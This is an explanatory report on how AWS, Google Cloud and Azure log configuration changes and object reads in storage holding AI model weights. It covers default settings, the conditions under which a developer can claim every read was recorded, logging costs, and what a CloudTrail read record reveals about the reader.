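# Logging of Configuration Changes and of Reads in Cloud Storage That Holds AI Model Weights

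## How model weights are stored in the cloud and how their use is logged

A trained AI model is a set of large files. Developers often keep these files in cloud storage, which is disk space that they rent in a provider's data centres and reach over a network. The largest providers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, can each record changes to the storage settings, such as who may open the storage, and reads of the files themselves. They record settings changes by default, but record reads only if the customer switches this on. A developer's statement that it has a record of everyone who read its model therefore depends on settings that an outsider cannot see.

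### Weights and checkpoints

Model weights are the numbers that a neural network learns in training. The training program adjusts them a little at each step to reduce the model's errors, and their final values determine most of what the model can do. Kimi K3, a large model that the Chinese developer Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (individual weights), and its files total 1.56 terabytes according to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. Each weight therefore takes up a little over half a byte on average.

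Moonshot gave these weights away, and as The Standard's *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3* (2026) explained, anyone can download such a model and run it on their own machines. Someone who stole a model that its developer meant to keep private could run it the same way. RAND (2024), a US research organisation that studied how to protect weights from theft, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights avoids that expense and needs only the model's architecture (the structure into which the weights fit) and the computing power to run it. RAND thought a thief might work out the architecture from the weights, and it put the computing cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The developer also cannot monitor the thief's copy or enforce usage rules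 on it. RAND reported that at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had already leaked irreversibly by 2024, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

Developers store checkpoints as well as the finished weights. A checkpoint is a snapshot that the training program saves during training, usually the weights at that moment plus whatever else the program needs to resume. Microsoft's *OpenAI transforms AI model development with Azure Blob Storage* (2025) describes OpenAI saving one every several minutes. If hardware fails, the researchers restore the latest checkpoint and continue. They can also return to an earlier one, change some settings and train again from there to compare the results. A 90-day training run that saved a checkpoint every five minutes would write about 26,000 of them. A developer may well delete most, but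 the late ones that remain are close to the finished model and worth nearly as much to a thief. Engineers also use the word "checkpoint" for the finished files that a company loads to serve its users.

### Buckets, requests and permissions

Model weight files are usually kept in object storage. In S3, the object storage service from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, a customer creates containers called buckets and puts objects in them. AWS's *Working with objects in Amazon S3* defines an object as a file together with some information about it. Each object has a name, called its key, and can hold up to 50 terabytes, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 objects overview*. All of Kimi K3 would fit in one object, though developers usually split a large model across many files. Microsoft's equivalent, Azure Blob Storage, has "containers" in place of buckets and "blobs" in place of objects, and groups the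 containers into storage accounts.

OpenAI's use of Azure is the best documented case. In *Supercharging OpenAI Training with Azure Blob Storage*, Microsoft managers Vallery and Devaraju (2024) drew the training pipeline with both the checkpoints and the base model weights in object storage. Microsoft's *Azure Storage innovations* describes the same service as the foundation on which OpenAI trains its models and serves them to users. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) refers to "research storage accounts containing sensitive model weights."

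A program accesses an object by sending a request over the network. The request specifies the object and the operation (fetch, replace or delete), and is made under an identity called the principal. A principal may be a person, a program or a role, which is an identity with its own permissions that people or programs take on when they need it. A permission is a rule that lets a given principal carry out a given operation on a given resource. S3 buckets and objects are private by default, and the owner must explicitly grant access to anyone else.

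Before a server can load a model from cloud storage, someone has to put the weights in a bucket. Microsoft's (2026) instructions for an openly available model use two commands, one to download the files and one to copy them into a storage container. The model then has an address in storage, and any server with permission can load it from there.

When traffic rises, the developer's scheduling software may start another server, which has no copy of the model. The program that will run the model takes on a serving role and receives a credential, a piece of data that proves to the storage service which role is making a request. The program then requests the first file. The storage service checks the credential and whether the serving role may fetch objects from that bucket, then sends the bytes. The program does the same for every other file, often fetching a large file in pieces so that several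 transfers can run at once. It places the weights in the memory of the server's graphics processors, and the server can then answer users. One load therefore produces many requests, and it can happen without any employee taking action.

Loads of this kind happen often. Deshmukh and Sethuraman (2026), in *Stream Model Weights to NVIDIA GPU (vLLM) from Azure Blob Storage*, list three ordinary causes: a spike in traffic, a failed machine and the rollout of a new version. In each case, the new server has to load tens of gigabytes before it can do any work. The largest models require more, and NVIDIA describes checkpoints of hundreds of gigabytes or even a terabyte. NVIDIA also lists another cause, a form of training in which the trainers keep sending updated weights to the machines that try them out.

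RAND argued in 2024 that the size of frontier models makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. This is plausible when the copy leaves over an external connection. A model the size of Kimi K3, 1.56 terabytes, would take about 21 minutes to transfer at 10 gigabits per second, and a defender could notice the surge in traffic. Within the storage service, the same transfer could be much faster. Microsoft gives OpenAI's storage throughput as 10 terabits per second, and at that rate the copy would take about 1.25 seconds. Traffic volume alone is therefore unlikely to reveal one extra copy among the legitimate loads, so an investigator needs records of individual requests.

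### Two planes, two logs

An audit log records who did what to which resource, and when. In CloudTrail, Amazon's audit logging service, each entry is called an event, which AWS's *CloudTrail concepts* defines as "the record of an activity in an AWS account". Whether CloudTrail records an activity depends on which of two groups the activity belongs to.

AWS's *Control planes and data planes* explains that the names of the groups come from network routers. A router's data plane moves packets of data according to rules, and its control plane creates and distributes those rules. Cloud providers apply the same distinction to their services. The control plane covers operations that create, configure or delete a resource, such as making a new bucket or changing who may open it. The data plane covers operations on the resource's contents, which for storage means fetching and storing objects.

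AWS includes "read/describe" among control-plane operations, but these operations return a description of the resource, such as how a queue is configured, not its contents. The kind of read that matters for theft is a request for the object that holds the weights, which is a data-plane operation.

The control plane and the data plane have separate logs. The configuration log records control-plane operations, which Amazon calls management events. If a customer turns on read logging, it records each request for an object or part of one. Amazon classes these entries as data events and notes that they are often high-volume. For example, an engineer may change a bucket's permissions a few times a year, while servers loading model weights fetch objects from it all day.

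An example shows what each log can record. An engineer at an AI developer wants a team to test a new model, so on Monday the engineer grants the team's role access to the bucket that holds the model's checkpoint. On Tuesday a program running under that role downloads the checkpoint. A month later, a program running under the same role downloads it again.

| Step | Amazon's name for the operation | Plane | Log that can hold it |
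|---|---|---|---|
| Monday: the engineer grants the role access to the bucket | AttachRolePolicy | Control | Configuration log |
| Tuesday: the role downloads the checkpoint | GetObject | Data | Read log, if read logging is on |
| A month later: the role downloads it again | GetObject | Data | Read log, if read logging is on |

AttachRolePolicy and GetObject are Amazon's names for two operations. *CloudTrail concepts* gives AttachRolePolicy as an example of a management event, and AWS's *What are the differences between data events and management events in CloudTrail?* lists GetObject among the data events.

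If the developer has only the configuration log, an investigator can find Monday's grant, with the engineer's identity and the time. The log is evidence of who could have read the weights, but it does not show whether the role then read the checkpoint, or how many times.

The third step matters most for theft because it involves no configuration change. The permission that the engineer granted on Monday stays in force until it expires or someone removes it, and until then the role can download whatever the permission covers. This standing access is a normal part of running a model. The serving role in the earlier example needs it so that new servers can load the weights when traffic rises. An intruder who steals that role's credential gets the same access without changing any permission, so the configuration log may contain no new entries.

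Developers can limit who has access to model weights and for how long. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that more than one person had to approve access to storage holding model weights, and that access to sensitive resources expired after a set period. Expiry limits how long a forgotten permission can do harm, but it does not record what the holder read in the meantime.

### The completeness claim

A developer that wants to reassure others about its weights might claim that every read of them over a stated period was recorded. This completeness claim is much stronger than saying that the developer restricts access or has seen no sign of theft. If the record is complete and contains no read by a stranger, then no stranger read the weights in that period. If the record has gaps, the absence of such a read is weak evidence, because a theft could have gone unrecorded.

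Outside reviewers, such as regulators, auditors and a developer's customers, mostly have to take a company's word about its security. RAND argued that AI companies' published safety commitments can work only if outsiders also understand how a company's security measures "translate into actual security".

Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other firms, discovered on October 6, 2026 that someone had used its internal credentials without authorisation. In its first notice, the company reported no detected access to customers' models or datasets, according to the Chinese-language news report *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026). Fireworks hired investigators from the security firm Palo Alto Networks, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026), and published an update on November 9. For a limited set of accounts, the breach had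 reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", in the company's words as quoted in *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (Claims Journal, 2026). For about a month, affected customers had a notice of no detected access when there had been access. A complete set of read records, properly searched, would let a company say that there was no access, rather than only that it had detected none.

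The completeness claim depends on all six of its premises. If any one is false, a read may have gone unrecorded.

1. **Read logging was on wherever the developer stored the weights.** The weights may sit in several buckets, accounts and regions. OpenAI, for one, moves data between Azure regions to wherever it has processors free.
2. **Read logging ran without a break from the first checkpoint.** If a developer switched it on only when the model was released, the months of training before that have no read records.
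3. **No filter left out any reads.** Customers can choose which data-plane operations to log, so read logging can be on and still cover only some of the requests.
4. **Every request produced a record, and that record reached the log and stayed there.** The storage service has to generate an entry, the provider has to deliver it, and the developer has to keep it for as long as the claim covers.
5. **The record identifies the reader and the object.** In the example, an investigator would need to learn from Tuesday's entry that this role fetched this checkpoint. An entry without the object's name could refer to any file in the bucket.
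6. **No one read the weights from an unlogged copy.** Each server that loads the model ends up holding the weights, and anyone who copies them from the server sends no request to the bucket.

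## What Amazon, Google and Microsoft log by default

The first two premises of the completeness claim require read logging to be on everywhere and from the start. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all keep a configuration log by default but leave read logging off for new customers. They differ in how long they keep the configuration log, how much storage a single read-logging setting covers, and how long read records last.

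### Amazon

CloudTrail is on in every AWS account from the day the customer opens it. By default it keeps an event history, which AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history* describes as an immutable, searchable record of the past 90 days of management events, free to view. For S3, the event history covers operations on buckets, and AWS's *Amazon S3 CloudTrail events* gives creating a bucket, deleting one and changing its policy as examples. Monday's grant in the earlier example would appear there too. The engineer could not remove it, and neither could an intruder who tampered with the account's other CloudTrail settings, because those settings do not affect the event history.

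The event history keeps the entry for only 90 days, but the permission may still be in force after that. If the role can still fetch the checkpoint four months later, the history no longer shows who gave it access.

In June 2018 AWS (2018) extended the event history to all management events, including requests that only list or describe resources. The event history still excludes data events, even for a customer that has switched on read logging, because the read records are stored elsewhere. An investigator who searches the event history for downloads of a checkpoint will find none, even if the checkpoint was downloaded many times.

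The search tool also covers only one account and one Region (a geographic group of data centres) at a time, and it can filter on only one attribute besides the date. A developer with weights in four Regions would have to run each search four times.

A customer that wants a longer record, or any record of reads, usually sets up a trail, which delivers events as files to an S3 bucket that the customer chooses. The customer can keep those files for as long as it likes, according to AWS's *How CloudTrail works*. But a trail does not record data events, including reads, unless the customer adds them, according to AWS's *Logging data events*. A company could therefore truthfully tell an auditor that it has kept its CloudTrail files for five years, even if none of them records a read.

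AWS's *WKLD.07*, an item in Amazon's security guidance for startups, gives the steps for adding data events to an existing trail:

1. In the CloudTrail console, open "Trails" and choose the trail.
2. Under "Data events", choose "Edit", and select S3 as the source.
3. Clear the "Read" and "Write" boxes for all current and future buckets, then browse for the bucket to log.
4. For that bucket, tick "Read", "Write" or both, and update the trail.

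Selecting buckets one at a time limits the cost, but it leaves out any bucket that engineers create later for the next model. A ready-made template covers all of the account's buckets, including future ones, but only in the Regions the trail applies to. A trail created in the console applies to all the Regions enabled in the account, whereas one created from the command line applies to a single Region unless the engineer specifies otherwise.

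Selectors, the rules that determine which data events a trail records, must also specify the right resource type. Objects in ordinary S3 buckets have the type AWS::S3::Object, while objects in directory buckets, which use the S3 Express One Zone storage class, have the type AWS::S3Express::Object. A trail whose selectors specify only AWS::S3::Object will not record reads from a directory bucket.

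A company with many AWS accounts can create an organisation trail, which applies to all of them and which the individual accounts cannot modify or delete. A bucket owner's trail can also record requests from other people's accounts. In an AWS example, a user fetches an object from someone else's bucket. The owner's trail records the request because the owner has selected that bucket for logging, and the user's own trail records it too.

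CloudTrail Lake, Amazon's searchable store for these events, also left data events out by default. Amazon closed it to new customers on May 31, 2026, according to AWS's *CloudTrail Lake availability change*, though existing customers can still use it. Another feature produces five-minute summaries of data events, showing how often each resource was used and by whom. AWS generates these summaries only for resources that a trail already covers, so a customer with read logging off gets none.

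### Google

Google Cloud records configuration changes in its Admin Activity audit logs. Customers cannot configure, exclude or disable these logs. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview*, Google generates them even if the customer disables its logging service's API. Google Cloud keeps them for 400 days, more than four times as long as Amazon keeps its event history, and customers cannot change this period.

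Everything else that a user does in Cloud Storage, Google's object storage service, belongs in the Data Access audit logs, which are off by default. Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs with Cloud Storage* divides them into three types:

- **ADMIN_READ** covers requests that read settings, such as listing the buckets in a project or looking up who has access to one.
- **DATA_READ** covers requests that read contents, such as fetching an object, listing the objects in a bucket or copying an object.
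- **DATA_WRITE** covers requests that change contents, such as creating or deleting an object.

ADMIN_READ matters because an intruder looking for weights may well begin by listing the buckets and checking who can open them. Amazon's event history includes requests that list and describe resources, so it would record this kind of search by default. Google would record it only if the customer had turned on ADMIN_READ.

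Copying an object between buckets in Google's cloud involves a read and a write. Google logs neither by default, even though the copy may end up in a bucket with looser permissions. If both types of logging are on, the operation produces two entries.

Google makes an exception for BigQuery, its database service for analysing large tables, which writes Data Access logs by default and does not let customers disable them. The exception is slightly narrower than Google's overview suggests. Google Cloud's *Enable Data Access audit logs* limits it to "some BigQuery services" and says that customers have to turn on the logs for the BigQuery Reservation API. The exception does not cover weights that a developer keeps as files in Cloud Storage.

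To turn on read logging in Google's console, an administrator opens the "Audit Logs" page under "IAM & Admin" and selects a project (Google's basic unit for grouping resources), a folder of projects or the whole organisation. The administrator then selects Cloud Storage in the table of services, ticks "Data Read" under "Permission types", and saves. The setting is part of the IAM policy, the document that lists who has which permissions, so an engineer can also change it with commands by downloading the policy, adding the section below and uploading it again.

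```
"auditConfigs": [
  {
    "service": "storage.googleapis.com",
    "auditLogConfigs": [ { "logType": "DATA_READ" } ]
  }
]
```

If an administrator makes this change for the whole organisation, it applies to every existing and new project, and nobody can turn it off for a single project. A developer that did this before creating its first bucket, and exempted no one, would meet the first two premises for all its storage at Google. Google Cloud's *Best practices for Cloud Audit Logs* similarly recommends setting the policy for the organisation, checking it in a test project, and only then creating the projects for development and production.

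Google stores the read records separately from the Admin Activity logs and deletes them after 30 days unless the customer sets another retention period, from 1 to 3,650 days. At the end of a 90-day training run, a developer that had turned on DATA_READ but kept the default retention period could see who had read the checkpoints in the last 30 days but not before then. It could still see who had changed permissions at any point in the run.

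An outside reviewer also needs the right role to see whether read records exist. Google's "Logs Viewer" role gives access to Admin Activity logs but not to Data Access logs in their default location, which require the "Private Logs Viewer" role. A reviewer with only the "Logs Viewer" role would find no read records there, even if the developer had them.

### Microsoft

Azure records configuration changes in its activity log. Microsoft's *Activity log in Azure Monitor* says that Azure collects this log automatically, that customers cannot change or delete its entries, and that Azure deletes them after 90 days. The log typically omits all reads, including reads of settings, so in this respect it is closer to Google's default than to Amazon's.

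Customers can export the activity log to keep it for longer. Microsoft says a common reason to do this is to preserve the name of whoever created a resource, because Azure stores it nowhere else. If a developer creates a storage account on the first day of a 90-day training run and doesn't export the log, the record of who created the account will expire at about the time the model is finished.

Blob reads belong to a separate group that Microsoft calls resource logs. Microsoft's *Azure Blob Storage monitoring data reference* lists three categories for blob storage: StorageRead, StorageWrite and StorageDelete. Azure generates the entries automatically but does not collect or store them until the customer creates a diagnostic setting, according to Microsoft's *Monitor Azure Blob Storage*. This setting specifies which logs to collect and where to send them.

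Microsoft's *Diagnostic settings in Azure Monitor* sets out the steps. In the resource's menu, the customer opens "Diagnostic settings" under "Monitoring" and chooses "Add diagnostic setting". The customer then names the setting, ticks the categories to collect (here StorageRead), and picks at least one existing destination. This can be a Log Analytics workspace (a database for searching logs), another storage account, an event hub (which streams entries to other software), or a partner company's product. Azure's web portal does not allow a storage account to receive its own logs, because writing each log entry would produce another entry to log.

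The customer can select a category group instead of individual categories. The group "allLogs" includes every category for the resource, and "audit" includes those that record customers' interactions with data or settings. A diagnostic setting cannot filter logs within a category, so a developer that collects StorageRead cannot use the setting to exclude one container. Amazon's and Google's logging settings both allow finer exclusions.

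Each resource needs its own diagnostic setting, so a developer with many storage accounts has to set up every one, including those that engineers create in a hurry. Administrators can automate this with Azure Policy, a service that applies rules to an organisation's resources. Without such automation, a new storage account starts with read logging off.

Microsoft expects new logging settings to start producing data within 90 minutes. A training program that saved a checkpoint every five minutes could write 18 of them in that time. If no data arrives within 24 hours, Microsoft says there may have been nothing to log or the routing may be faulty, so an archive of old checkpoints that nobody opens would look the same as one with broken logging.

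How long the read records last depends on where they are stored. A storage account can keep them indefinitely, and Microsoft advises customers who want to prevent later changes to use immutable storage.

Azure collects some figures about storage traffic without a diagnostic setting, including the number of requests and the bytes that left the account. These totals do not identify the principal or the blob.

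### The three sets of defaults compared

The table gives the position of a customer that has changed nothing, followed by the change that turns on read logging.

| | Amazon | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration log | CloudTrail event history | Admin Activity audit logs | Activity log |
| Kept by default for | 90 days | 400 days | 90 days |
| Customer's control over it | Cannot alter entries; trail settings have no effect on it | Cannot configure, exclude or disable it | Cannot change or delete entries |
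| Requests that only list or look up settings | Recorded | Not recorded (ADMIN_READ is off) | Typically not recorded |
| Reads of stored objects | Not recorded | Not recorded | Not stored |
| Switch for read logging | Data events for S3, added to a trail | DATA_READ, in an audit configuration | StorageRead, in a diagnostic setting with a destination |
| Widest reach of one switch | Every account in the organisation, with an organisation trail | Every project in the organisation | One resource, unless Azure Policy creates the settings |
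| Read records kept for | As long as the customer keeps the files | 30 days, unless the customer changes it | Depends on the destination |

The providers' documentation still gave these defaults in mid-2026. The changes that year were to products and prices. Amazon closed CloudTrail Lake to new customers, and Microsoft began charging for log exports from more types of resource.

### Why read logging is off, and when the providers advise turning it on

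Google says Data Access logs are off by default "because they can generate large volumes of data." Amazon is less explicit about its reason, but mentions the volume and the extra charge where it describes the default. Microsoft focuses on cost in its documentation and advises customers to collect only the log categories they need.

The providers seem to leave logging of storage reads off by default because they judge that most customers don't want to pay for it, rather than because of technical limits. Google logs reads in BigQuery by default, and Azure generates an entry for each blob request whether or not anyone stores it. A shop that keeps its product photographs in a bucket may serve them millions of times a day and would gain little from a record of each request. Private model weights are unusual because a single unauthorised read of a few files could expose the whole model.

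AWS tells startups to log data events for any bucket with "sensitive or business-critical data", so that they can detect and investigate unauthorised access to individual objects. Weights that a developer means to keep private are business-critical, so by this advice the developer should not leave the bucket that holds them on the default setting.

Google Cloud recommends enabling Data Access logs "when possible", saying they help its support staff troubleshoot problems. It also suggests that, to save money, customers can probably exclude these logs in development projects. This is sensible for an ordinary software company, whose development projects tend to hold test data, but an AI developer may keep its training checkpoints in such a project. If the developer followed the suggestion, it would log reads of the released weights but not of the checkpoints that led up to them.

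Microsoft treats read logging as optional. Its *Best practices for monitoring Azure Blob Storage* tells customers who want to audit data-plane operations to use the resource logs and export the entries through a diagnostic setting.

### Why turning it on later does not recover earlier reads

Read logging records only requests made after it is turned on. In the running example, the role downloads the checkpoint on Tuesday and again a month later. If the developer turns on read logging two weeks after the first download, it will have a record of the second download but not the first. For that first week, it will have only the configuration log's entry for Monday's grant.

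If a customer had not turned on logging of reads, the customer cannot later get records of those reads from any of the three providers. Google does not write Data Access entries for Cloud Storage while those logs are off. Azure generates entries for reads but does not store them without a diagnostic setting. Amazon leaves data events out of the event history, and a trail records them only if it was set to select them.

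Amazon and Google offer tools for copying old log records, but these tools cannot create records of events that were never logged. Amazon lets existing CloudTrail Lake customers copy past events into it from a trail, and AWS describes the copy as a snapshot of events that the trail had already logged. Google lets customers copy old log entries into Cloud Storage if the entries are still in one of its log stores.

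When an AWS service adds a new kind of event, Amazon's configuration log, the event history, records it only from then on. AWS warns that a full 90-day record including the new events will take 90 days to build up.

If a company learned of a break-in after it had begun, as Fireworks AI did, and then found read logging off, it could turn logging on within minutes and watch what the intruder did next. But it would have no record of reads from the days or weeks before the discovery, the period its customers would ask about first.

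For the same reason, a developer that intends to make the completeness claim has to set up read logging before it stores any weights. It can create the bucket or storage account, turn on read logging, fetch a test file, and wait for the record of that fetch to arrive, which may take as long as 90 minutes on Azure. The training program should save its first checkpoint there only after the record arrives.

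## What it costs to log every read of the weights

Amazon charges for each read record it delivers, while Google and Microsoft charge by the gigabyte of log. The total cost depends mostly on the number of requests. Buckets that hold only model weights receive far fewer requests than buckets that hold training data, so logging reads of the weights is cheap by an AI developer's standards.

### What each provider charges

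AWS charges $0.10 for every 100,000 data events that a trail delivers to a bucket, or $1 per million. It delivers the first copy of management events free and charges $2.00 per 100,000 for later copies, twenty times the rate for data events. Because each data event is cheap to log, read logging is expensive only when there are many reads.

According to AWS's *Managing CloudTrail trail costs*, CloudTrail charges for every copy of a data event, including the first. If an organisation trail and an account's own trail both log reads from the bucket that holds the weights, the developer pays twice to log each read.

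Google Cloud charges $0.50 per gibibyte (GiB, about 1.07 gigabytes) of log entries it stores, after a free 50 GiB per project each month. The price includes 30 days of storage and any number of searches. Keeping entries longer costs $0.01 per GiB per month. Google stores Admin Activity logs for free.

Microsoft also provides its activity log free. The charge for read records depends on where the customer sends them, according to Microsoft's *Azure Monitor pricing*. Microsoft charges for ingestion when records go to a Log Analytics workspace, at a rate that varies with the customer's plan. It charges for export when they go to a storage account, an event hub or a partner company, and it lists StorageRead among the categories that cost money to export.

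The rates vary by region. Pump's *Azure Monitor Pricing*, a third-party guide for 2026, lists $2.30 per gigabyte for the Analytics plan, after 5 free gigabytes a month, and $0.50 for the more limited Basic plan. Dynatrace, a monitoring company that receives such logs as a partner, lists an export charge of $0.25 per gigabyte. Microsoft prices exports to a storage account separately, so the rate for those may differ.

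### One checkpoint, read by a thousand servers

Suppose a developer keeps a checkpoint of 1 tebibyte (TiB, about 1.1 terabytes) in S3, and its servers fetch it in pieces of 8 mebibytes (MiB). A tebibyte is 2^40 bytes and 8 MiB is 2^23 bytes, so one full read takes 2^17 (131,072) requests, each of which produces one data event.

- **One full read:** 131,072 events at $0.10 per 100,000 cost about $0.13.
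- **A thousand servers, each loading the checkpoint once:** about 131 million events cost about $131.
- **The same thousand servers loading it every day for 30 days:** about 3.9 billion events cost about $3,900.

The charge grows in proportion to the number of loads, so logging ten thousand servers on the same schedule would cost about $39,000 a month. It also grows with the size of the model. Logging one full read of Kimi K3, which is 1.56 terabytes, would cost about $0.19.

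The piece size of 8 MiB is an assumption. If the pieces were twice as large, the program would make half as many requests, which would halve the logging charge.

| Piece size | Requests per full read | Logging one full read | A thousand servers, daily for 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MiB | 1,048,576 | $1.05 | $31,457 |
| 8 MiB | 131,072 | $0.13 | $3,932 |
| 64 MiB | 16,384 | $0.016 | $492 |
| 1 GiB | 1,024 | $0.001 | $31 |

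The program that loads the weights determines the piece size. A developer can therefore lower its logging bill by having its servers fetch larger pieces, while still logging every read.

Logging a read costs two and a half times as much as the read itself. AWS's *Amazon S3* lists a price of $0.0004 per 1,000 requests to fetch objects from standard storage, or $0.04 per 100,000, compared with $0.10 per 100,000 for logging. For the month in the example, the developer would pay about $1,570 for the requests and $3,930 for logging them.

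That ratio is high mainly because reads within Amazon's cloud are cheap. AWS does not charge for moving data from a bucket to servers in the same Region, so a server can load the whole checkpoint for about five cents. Filebase's *AWS S3 Pricing in 2026* lists a standard storage rate of $0.023 per gigabyte per month for a US Region. At that rate, storing the checkpoint for a month costs $23.55, about as much as logging 180 full reads.

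### Storing and searching the records

The developer also has to keep the records and be able to search them. The cost depends on the size of each record, and the best available measurement comes from a different service. *Estimating Azure Diagnostics Cost* (hspinto, 2022), a guide by a Microsoft employee, found that audit entries for Azure's password and key store averaged 912 bytes in a Log Analytics workspace. Microsoft says the size it bills there is often less than half that of the full entry. The estimates below therefore assume 1,000 bytes per read record in a Log Analytics workspace and 2,000 bytes everywhere else.

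On those assumptions, the month's 3.9 billion read records take up about 7,300 GiB. This is what they would cost with each provider if servers on all three clouds fetched the checkpoint in 8 MiB pieces.

| Destination of the read records | Price | Cost of the month's records |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon: trail to an S3 bucket | $0.10 per 100,000 events | $3,932, plus storage |
| Amazon: CloudWatch | $0.75 per GiB | $5,493 |
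| Google: log bucket | $0.50 per GiB after the first 50 | $3,637 |
| Microsoft: Log Analytics, Analytics plan | $2.30 per GB after the first 5 | $9,032 |
| Microsoft: Log Analytics, Basic plan | $0.50 per GB | $1,966 |
| Microsoft: export | $0.25 per GB | $1,966 |

If the records were twice as large, every figure except the first would roughly double. The figure for Microsoft's Analytics plan is probably too high, because Microsoft offers discounts to customers who commit to at least 100 gigabytes a day, and the example produces about 131.

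Storage adds little to the cost of an Amazon trail. CloudTrail compresses its files, and AWS says they typically expand five to ten times when unzipped. The month's compressed records would therefore take up 730 to 1,470 GiB and cost $17 to $34 a month to store. After a year of keeping every month's records, a developer would be paying $200 to $400 a month for storage.

Google's free allowance matters more to small developers. The 50 GiB allowance holds about 27 million records of 2,000 bytes each, enough to log around 200 full reads of the checkpoint. A developer who loads the checkpoint fewer times than that in a month would pay nothing if the project's other logs left enough room.

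Google's price and Microsoft's Analytics plan include searches, but the cheaper options don't. Microsoft's Basic plan charges for each gigabyte that a search scans, and an Amazon trail leaves compressed files in a bucket, which the customer needs another tool to search. Existing CloudTrail Lake customers pay $0.005 per gigabyte scanned, so one search through the whole month's records would cost them at most $37. Loading the records into Lake costs much more, at $0.75 per gigabyte, including a year's storage.

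AWS directs new customers to CloudWatch, its monitoring service, instead of Lake. CloudWatch can receive data events without a trail, for $0.25 per gigabyte delivered and $0.50 per gigabyte ingested. This is cheaper than a trail only if the records average less than about 1,430 bytes. AWS also sells automatic five-minute summaries and an automatic search for unusual activity. Each costs a further $0.03 per 100,000 data events analysed, or about $1,180 for the month in the example if it covers every event.

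A developer that mainly wants an archive can spend less by keeping read records out of the log buckets and sending them straight to Cloud Storage. Google does not charge for routing log entries, so the developer pays only to store them. Google Cloud's *Cloud Logging* suggests exporting logs this way to keep them for longer at lower cost. The developer would then need its own way of searching them.

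Amazon also has a cheaper option, server access logs. These are text files with a line for each request to a bucket, and the customer pays only to store them. sysdesign-wiki's *S3 server access logs* summarises a September 2025 account by engineers at Yelp, the review site, who use these logs across the company's buckets. The engineers judged that data events, at $1 per million, could cost orders of magnitude more. But Amazon delivers server access logs on a best-effort basis, so some lines may never arrive, and a customer who relies on them cannot be sure that every read was recorded.

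### Whether the cost justifies leaving read logging off

The cost argument is strongest against logging reads from every bucket a developer has. AI companies read their training data far more often than their weights, and often in much smaller pieces. One pass over a petabyte of training data, stored as 1-megabyte objects, takes a billion requests, which Amazon would charge about $1,000 to log. If researchers ran the equivalent of ten passes a day, a month of logging would cost about $300,000, and nearly all of the records would describe routine reads of training data.

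This cost depends on how the developer stores its data. If it packed the same petabyte into large files and read them in 8 MiB pieces, one full read would take about 119 million requests and cost $119 to log. But a developer may have good reasons to keep its data in small objects, and reorganising a petabyte is a lot of work just to save on logging.

The argument is much weaker for the buckets that hold weights, because developers can log reads of only those buckets. On Amazon, a developer can set a trail's selectors to cover individual buckets. On Google, it can put the weights in a separate project and turn on DATA_READ there. On Azure, it can put them in a separate storage account, so that it doesn't also pay to log reads of training data.

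Logging the reads of a thousand servers that each load a 1 TiB checkpoint every day would then cost about $47,000 a year on Amazon. That is about 0.06% of the $78 million that RAND cited as the cost of training GPT-4, so cost is a poor reason for an AI developer to leave read logging off for its weights.

Logging reads in selected buckets works only if the developer knows where every copy of the weights is. An engineer might copy a checkpoint to a scratch bucket for a quick test and forget about it. The log would record the engineer's program reading the original, but not later reads of the copy by anyone with access to the scratch bucket. Finding every copy is difficult in a large company, and logging the whole account would cover the scratch bucket without anyone having to find it.

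A developer can get most of that protection for much less by listing the buckets it does not want to log. AWS selectors can exclude data events as well as include them, so the developer could log every bucket except the few that hold its training data, which account for most of the cost. The trail would log reads of any new bucket from the start, as long as it covered the bucket's account and Region. Forgetting to exclude a busy bucket would increase the bill, whereas forgetting to add a bucket of weights to an inclusion list would leave its reads unrecorded.

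Google customers can do something similar with exclusion filters, which discard unwanted log entries before Google stores and charges for them. On either cloud, the developer would still have to keep weights out of the excluded buckets, because reads of a checkpoint saved there alongside training data would not be recorded.

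## What a read record says about who read what

The fifth premise of the completeness claim is that each read record identifies both the reader and the object. The object is usually easy to identify, but the reader is harder because the record contains a credential, which several people may share or someone may have stolen.

### An Amazon record, field by field

In the running example, a program using the testing team's role downloads a checkpoint on Tuesday. One of its requests might leave the record below in Amazon's log. The record uses Amazon's field names, but its values are fictional and some fields are omitted.

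```
{
  "eventTime": "2026-09-15T14:02:11Z",
  "eventName": "GetObject",
  "userIdentity": {
    "type": "AssumedRole",
    "arn": "arn:aws:sts::111122223333:assumed-role/ModelTesting/loader-17",
    "sessionContext": {
      "attributes": {
        "creationDate": "2026-09-15T13:58:40Z",
        "mfaAuthenticated": "false"
      }
    }
  },
  "sourceIPAddress": "10.0.4.27",
  "userAgent": "[model-loader/2.1]",
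  "requestParameters": {
    "bucketName": "example-checkpoints",
    "key": "run-12/step-90000/model-00003.safetensors"
  },
  "additionalEventData": {
    "AuthenticationMethod": "AuthHeader",
    "bytesTransferredOut": 8388608
  }
}
```

The `eventTime` is when Amazon completed the request, according to AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events*. The request may have arrived some time earlier if the program asked for a lot of data.

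The `userIdentity` block describes the principal. Its type, AssumedRole, means that the program was using a role. The string after `arn` contains the account number, the role (ModelTesting) and the session name (loader-17). A session is one period of using a role, and it has its own temporary credential. The block also shows when the session began and whether the user logged in with a second factor, such as a code from a phone. Programs don't usually use a second factor, so "false" is normal here.

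AWS's *Identifying presigned requests* explains that the `sourceIPAddress` is the address after the last network translation before the request reached S3. The address in the example is private, which fits a server in the developer's own cloud network. But if the developer's servers reach S3 through a NAT gateway, a device that lets many machines share one public address, every record will contain the gateway's address. An investigator could then tell which network the request came from, but not which server.

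The `userAgent` field describes the software that sent the request. The sender supplies this text and can write anything in it, so it is useful for finding patterns but not as proof.

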